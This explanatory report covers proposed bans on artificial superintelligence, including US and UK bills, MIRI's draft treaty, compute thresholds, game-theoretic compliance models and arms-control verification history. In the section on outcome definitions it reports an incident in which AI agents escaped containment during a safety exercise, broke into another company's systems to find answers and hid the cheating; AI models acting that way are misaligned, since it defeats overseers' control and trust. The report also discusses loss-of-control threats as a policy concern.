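# Bans on AI development and whether they can be verified and enforced

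## What would a ban on AI development prohibit?

A ban on AI development is a law or international agreement that forbids building AI systems beyond some level of ability or size. The bans that lawmakers and campaigners proposed in 2025 and 2026 target artificial superintelligence (ASI), which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Most of the proposals also restrict some work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because that work could lead to ASI. The proposed bans would leave most existing AI in use.

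Supporters of a ban fear that nobody could control an artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that it might kill or permanently disempower humanity. People disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A ban is hard to write in large part because nobody has yet built an ASI, so lawmakers have to define what they are prohibiting without an example to examine.

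### How developers make a frontier model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Developers set them through a process called training. They start with random values and feed in data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Developers usually train the model on broad text in a long first stage, then train it in shorter stages to follow instructions and do tasks such as programming. Inference, or use, comes after training. The model answers requests with its weights fixed, often with many copies running at once.

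A model's behaviour emerges from training, not from lines of code, so engineers cannot reliably predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues treat this as a central reason to stop dangerous systems before training, when there is no system yet to contain.

Training an AI system requires data, algorithms and AI chips, which are processors that firms such as Nvidia design for training and running AI and sell mainly to data centres. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips working together. The computing power used to train or run a system is called compute and is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations in it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and a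 run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger than one of 10^22. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

A common rule of thumb for language models links the size of a run to choices that the developer makes beforehand:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For every weight and every token, the computer performs roughly two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The developer roughly knows the total before training begins.

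Because chips differ in speed, proposals count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. The H100 is a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022 and performs on the order of 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats common in training.

### Permanent bans, halts, pauses and pacing

Proposals to ban or pause AI development differ a good deal, although people often use the two words interchangeably in public debate. The simplest way to tell the proposals apart is by what would end the restriction.

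A permanent ban has no end date, so only a new law or treaty could lift it. A conditional halt stops the work until a stated condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that they know how to build ASI safely, and it never ends if the condition is never met. A pause stops the work for a limited time, with the expectation that it will resume. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

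One bill can combine several of these. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Setting those rules is a much lower bar than reaching scientific agreement about safety. A halt can also apply to an input instead of AI itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

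Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without prohibiting it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in September 2026, and some AI companies have made similar appeals. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but thought them too weak. He wanted governments to license AI companies before development and before release, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Other development could continue under license.

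A ban's effect also depends on whom it binds. A national law binds people and companies within one country's jurisdiction, while a treaty binds states, which must then pass and enforce their own laws. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, a national ban could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Both of the national bills below include a duty to seek an international agreement.

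### The main proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. The statement has no legal force, and it does not specify who would judge the consensus, how to measure public support, or which activities would have to stop in the meantime.

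US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI and would pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written its rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers would have to submit their plans to the agency before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing agreements, and policies such as export controls, to keep others from building superintelligence anywhere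 in the world.

The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

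The British proposal began with ControlAI, a campaign group that drafted a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international one. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, also argued that Britain should ban superintelligence domestically before gathering a coalition of states for a global ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

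Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a treaty. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills of this type very rarely become law without government support, according to the legal news service Out-Law (*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the campaigners' view of the danger. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). A government could accept that principle without banning the development of any particular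 kind of AI.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In 2025, Scher and three colleagues on its governance team published a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on an executive council, which could admit other powers later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Members would cap the size of training runs, locate and monitor existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would use export controls against countries that stayed outside the agreement and, if those failed, stronger pressure.

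This too is a conditional halt, though the draft leaves open the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of success, consensus that its methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build it. They think this could take decades. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they set out a series of smaller steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

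### Who opposes a ban

President Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent. Roll Call reported that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China that one side will win outright. A less sweeping version of this argument, common well beyond the White House, is that restrictions at home would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause for this reason. MIRI's own estimate of six months lends the objection some support, at least when a country acts alone. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China, where the dispute is over whether China would sign and comply.

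Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that British ministers do not think a ban is the right approach but are exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Some campaigners on AI risk are also reluctant to back a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier the same month, he had urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

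Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own plan: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to centralise computing and keep track of researchers. They reply that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse of power, since a handful of people at one company might end up in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply depends on the premise that ASI is both feasible and near, and a reader who doubts it will think the plan accepts large, certain losses for a speculative gain.

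Others would rather build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues respond that some weapons, such as biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to defend against, and that even where defences eventually catch up, there may be a dangerous period before they do.

### Drawing the line by outcome

A legislature that bans superintelligence has to tell developers, inspectors and courts which systems the ban covers. The American and British bills define these systems by what they can do once finished.

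In their summary, Sanders and Casar give two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is an AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

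The bill's performance test is looser than its title suggests. MIRI's definition requires AI to be substantially better than people at everything, while the bill requires only that it match them across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist, and the ban's scope depends on which is meant. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reasoning models solved hard exam questions and that major technology companies credited AI with a substantial share of their code. Such models arguably already match an average adult over a broad range of tasks, though not the best specialist in every field. The clause on easy modification broadens the ban further, because it could cover a model that needs only some further training or extra software tools. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI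 systems, and the sponsors presumably do not mean to outlaw today's chatbots as superintelligence, but a prosecutor or judge would work from the bill's text.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Existing systems arguably have at least one of these capacities. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident at OpenAI, described in Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of the company's AI agents had escaped containment, broken into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. If that counts as deceiving humans, the ban covers models that companies already have, and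 the agency's first task would be to have such capabilities removed.

The disempowerment test has a different defect, which is that no laboratory can safely test whether a system is able to overthrow a government. Once a system had done so, the law could no longer be enforced against it. The performance test has a milder timing problem, since nobody can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. Developers are often unsure what a training run will produce, and Scher and colleagues note that the field lacks reliable ways to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A company could start a run in good faith and discover at the end that it had built something illegal.

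ControlAI's British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to defeat, bypass or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No one could apply this definition to a half-trained model, so the bill also restricts precursors to ASI. Those restrictions would have most of the practical effect.

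The proposal names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it with little or no meaningful human direction. Anyone who sets out to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills would commit an offence. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would see it as a meaningful increase. If the improvement is a by-product, the court would presume that the developer had run a substantial risk, then ask whether a reasonable person would have gone ahead.

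Evaluators can already test a model for hacking skill, even partway through training, so a limit on that skill is far easier to apply than a limit on superintelligence itself. It is also much more likely to affect ordinary AI development, because a model that gets better at programming tends to get better at finding flaws in programs. ControlAI anticipated this overlap, so its draft requires ministers to regulate abilities that are likely to carry over into a forbidden skill. Read strictly, that requirement could stop most general-purpose frontier training in Britain, while on a lenient reading its effect would depend largely on which precautions ministers prescribed and whose expert the court believed.

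The draft forbids outright automated AI research and development, in which AI systems carry out a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A developer could comply by having a person specify or approve the aims and methods before each material stage, so the protection this gives depends on how closely that person examines them.

### Drawing the line by compute

When Sanders argued for an agreement with China, he cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty the two leaders signed in 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could identify and count these missiles without judging how dangerous each one was. A compute threshold is meant to give an AI ban a similarly checkable limit. The British draft would require large suppliers of compute to record who their customers are, how much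 compute they use and for what purpose, but it sets no numerical cap.

The MIRI draft forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval and are monitored, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule does not affect personal computers or small laboratories but does cover anyone with a sizeable data centre.

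These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January of that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. Under the agreement, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. The limit is this low because no one knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous system. If the limit is too low, the parties lose useful technology but can raise it later, whereas a limit that is too high could be fatal.

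How well the two rules fit together is a matter of arithmetic. Assume that each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed and that a training run achieves half of this on average, as chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. One chip then contributes 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and

training time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

Sixteen chips have a combined rate of 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 FLOP would take 125 million seconds, or about four years.

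| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 9 days |

Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten these times and a badly run cluster would lengthen them, perhaps by a factor of two either way. Shifts of that size would not close the gap between the rows.

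The hardware rule does little to protect the lower threshold. A small firm could lawfully own sixteen chips, run them for three weeks without telling anyone, and pass the point at which it needed approval. The rule protects the upper threshold much better. Reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year would take about 64 chips, four times the permitted number. Reaching it within a month would take roughly 770 chips and cost about $24 million at 2025 prices. A group that kept to sixteen chips would need four years to train a model smaller than one that China released in early 2025.

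Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A very large run might produce a specialised system that threatens nobody, which is why the MIRI draft makes exceptions for safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A run below the limit might produce a system more capable than the run's size suggests, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for the same result, makes this more likely every year. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before starting whether a run is legal, whereas under an outcome definition the developer may find out only when the model is finished.

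The bottom row of the table poses the biggest problem for inspectors. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden training run in a single weekend and run permitted chatbots for the rest of the year, so periodic visits could easily miss the violation. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers have developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can report what each chip is doing.

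## Why might a ban fail if compliance cannot be checked?

Each party to a ban gives up something valuable on the understanding that the others will too. If a large data centre can complete a forbidden training run in a weekend, a government that has stopped cannot easily tell whether its rival has stopped too. Critics conclude that no sensible government would stop first, or stay stopped for long. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much each side expects to gain by continuing while the others stop, and how likely it is to get caught.

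### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

People who doubt that a ban could hold usually describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. Some researchers think it is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, and breaks it only out of fear that the other will.

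Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two leading AI powers as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The table shows what one side would get in each paper's example. The numbers are invented, and the two columns use different scales.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
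|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0.6 | 0 |

With Gan's numbers, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, so both countries race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by holding back. Promising to hold back does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs.

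With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country that is sure its rival will hold back does the same, since holding back is then worth 10 and racing only 2. A country that expects its rival to race will race too. If *x* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*x* on average and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*), so holding back is better whenever *x* is above one ninth. This threshold is very low because the numbers so strongly favour mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

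In a trust dilemma, compliance checks are enough if they let each side see that the other has stopped. The checks must also lead to some penalty in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country still wants to race even when it knows its rival has stopped.

Katzke and Futerman address people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence and who assume it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, rivals might attack an American project before it finished, and losing control of the system would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman admit that a government might still race. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally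 bad, it will go ahead. Inspections that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On this definition, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. However, the formula leaves out the main reason for proposing a ban, the risk of a catastrophe that hits both countries. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is more distant.

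In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that which of these models applies depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the catastrophe is bad enough, both countries pause even without an agreement. When it is mild, both race, especially if they are close. In some cases between these extremes, each country will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

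Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly think losing control would do serious harm. One of them is Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition. Polls are weak evidence of what governments believe, though, and Trump's description of a race that one side will win outright is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The American and Chinese governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. A ban designed only to reassure them would fail if either was looking for a chance to cheat.

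### The same problem among companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no laboratory could realistically slow down by itself.

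Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already acted on this reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now includes some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

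In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development jointly. It would support a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The company warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the temptation to cheat quietly would be enormous (Quartz, 2026).

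This is a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep going, since it can always point to a competitor that has not stopped. Still, a legislature can bind all the companies in its country at once, send in auditors and prosecute those that cheat, so the companies do not have to trust each other. Rival states such as the United States and China have no authority above them that can do the same.

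### How long one country could pause alone

Scher and colleagues give an American pause six months, which may be too short. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it, because much Chinese progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy.

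Gan turns this into a formula. Let δ be the share of the remaining capability gap that copying closes each month, and let *u* be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Then

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower did all its own research, it would need six months to close a six-month lead. For it to need twelve, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies roughly 80% of its progress. This does not independently confirm the one-year estimate, because Gan took the twelve months from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying it implied. Nobody has measured that share directly.

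On either estimate, the leader must eventually start again or accept second place. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a mutual pause of the same length. An agreement has the advantage of allowing a longer pause, and a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance to 7%. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause is 79%.

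### Two conditions for an agreement

A simple model shows how much checking an agreement needs. Take a party that is deciding whether to cheat. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation in time to respond, *L* the loss if they do, and *G* the gain from cheating successfully. The party will comply if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

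Suppose cheating on a ban brings a gain of 10 if it goes undetected and a loss of 5 if it is caught. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be above two thirds. If the loss is 30, anything above one quarter is enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is large. But the gain matters just as much, and supporters and opponents of a ban agree that superintelligence could be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 30, the chance of detection would have to be above 77%.

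Inspections can also reduce the gain from cheating, because a project that has to stay small enough to hide will probably achieve less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with working checks would be more stable because a violator would find it harder to build up a large lead.

Deterrence is only half of the problem, since a government must also be willing to join. Let *B* be its benefit if both sides hold back, *S* the harm if it is left behind, and *q* the chance that its rival cheats without detection. Joining is worthwhile if

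(1 − *q*)*B* > *qS*, or equivalently *q* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *S*)

If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 40, the government will join only if it sees less than a one-in-five chance (*q* < 0.2) that its rival will cheat and get away with it.

The two conditions can require very different standards of inspection. The value of *q* is the chance that the rival tries to cheat, multiplied by the chance that nobody notices in time. If inspectors would catch 30% of violations, that is enough to deter a rational rival who would lose 30 if caught and gain 10 if not. A cautious government may still worry that the rival will miscalculate or take the risk anyway. Because 70% of attempts would succeed, the government will join only if it thinks the chance of an attempt is below about 29%. If inspectors would catch more than 80% of violations, it can join whatever it thinks of the rival's intentions. Between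 30% and 80%, its decision depends partly on how much it trusts the rival.

Gan's more elaborate model has the same feature. In its main example, a 32% chance of timely detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If a ban covers something that might kill everybody, its designers would presumably want a higher chance of timely detection.

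### Why the time available shrinks

Both conditions depend on detecting a secret project early enough to matter, and the time available to do so shrinks as a pause continues. Gan assumes that the two countries freeze their AI capabilities but continue to acquire chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and makes faster progress. A follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

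Inspectors who could be relied on to find a secret project within ten months would give enough warning at the start of the agreement, but a year later they would find it only after the follower had overtaken the leader. To keep deterring violations, the parties have to pay for more and more monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would last 11 months instead of 19.

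A country can catch up sooner if it is closely matched with the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and for how much countries value each outcome, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, which has paused development, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The broader point that initially adequate inspections will become inadequate if chips accumulate during a ban depends on fewer assumptions.

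### What the model leaves out

The two conditions assume that a violator who is caught will suffer the loss *L*. In Gan's model, the penalty is that the other country starts racing again. If both governments think a race would probably end in catastrophe, that threat is hard to believe, because the other country would rather fall behind than race. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is sustainable only from then until about the tenth month. The more dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is, the more a ban needs some other penalty, such as sanctions or force.

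The gain *G* is also uncertain, and might be negative. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, whereas a country that secretly builds a nuclear weapon does gain a weapon. A government that fully accepted this would have no reason to cheat. But the government most likely to cheat is the one most confident, perhaps wrongly, that it can control what it builds.

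Other omissions make the model too pessimistic or too optimistic by amounts that are hard to judge. It leaves out that countries deal with each other for decades, so cheating also puts future cooperation at risk. It also leaves out false alarms. An inspector who mistakes a permitted project for a forbidden one could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. A company or military unit might break the ban without telling its government, and threats against the government would then not deter it. Inspections have drawbacks too, including the risk of exposing secrets. No one can measure survival and commercial profit on a single scale with much confidence. The formulas are useful mainly for showing which quantities have opposing effects.

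### What happened under earlier treaties

States' attempts to ban or limit weapons have ranged from having no inspections, to inspecting only what members declared, to permanently stationing inspectors at a factory gate.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government, one of the treaty's three depositaries, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect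 the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Fear may have been part of the Soviet motive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoirs that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, and that he changed his mind after visiting their former weapons sites in 1991. This is one man's account, and he had reason to justify himself. But if other officials shared his belief, inspections would have helped by showing them that the United States was complying, as well as by catching Soviet violations.

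The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger verification system. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them routinely. By July 2023, the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory, but none ever has. This is probably partly because a government that demanded one and found nothing would embarrass itself and help to clear the suspect.

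Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention missed weapons that members had not declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW announced the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The evidence in both cases came from the victims and the places where they fell ill.

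Nuclear inspectors had a similar blind spot. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to put their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors mostly checked that declared material was still where it should be. They visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre regularly throughout the 1980s and found the declared fuel in order. But Iraq was also working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN gave inspectors far wider access and a defector told them what to look for.

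In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and research. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. Iran had not accepted it in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

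Better detection does not always stop a country from building a banned weapon. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors investigate further, eventually left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons, but they never signed the treaty. Even so, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes the common view that more countries would have nuclear weapons today without the NPT.

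The first missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, which each side promised not to obstruct. This worked well for large objects. In 1983, American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one, and the Soviet government conceded the violation six years later.

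The 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles went much further. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors were therefore allowed to measure what left the plant and X-ray the containers. Inspectors did not find some shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to its allies. These came to light in 1990, when East Germany disclosed its own. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States relied on its own intelligence to accuse Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

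American officials did not expect to catch every violation of START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons. In a 1989 assessment cited by Gan, the US government distinguished between gathering information, judging whether cheating mattered militarily, and having countermeasures ready in time. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between countries that had thousands of warheads each. Inspectors needed to find a large violation before it became dangerous, which was much easier than finding every violation.

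### Other explanations for the successes

The simplest alternative explanation is that states gave up weapons they did not much want. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty banning such weapons existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. By the 1990s, most large armies saw little use for poison gas against well-protected troops. The United States and the Soviet Union could scrap their ground-launched missiles because they still had submarines and bombers. Many countries without nuclear weapons were under American protection.

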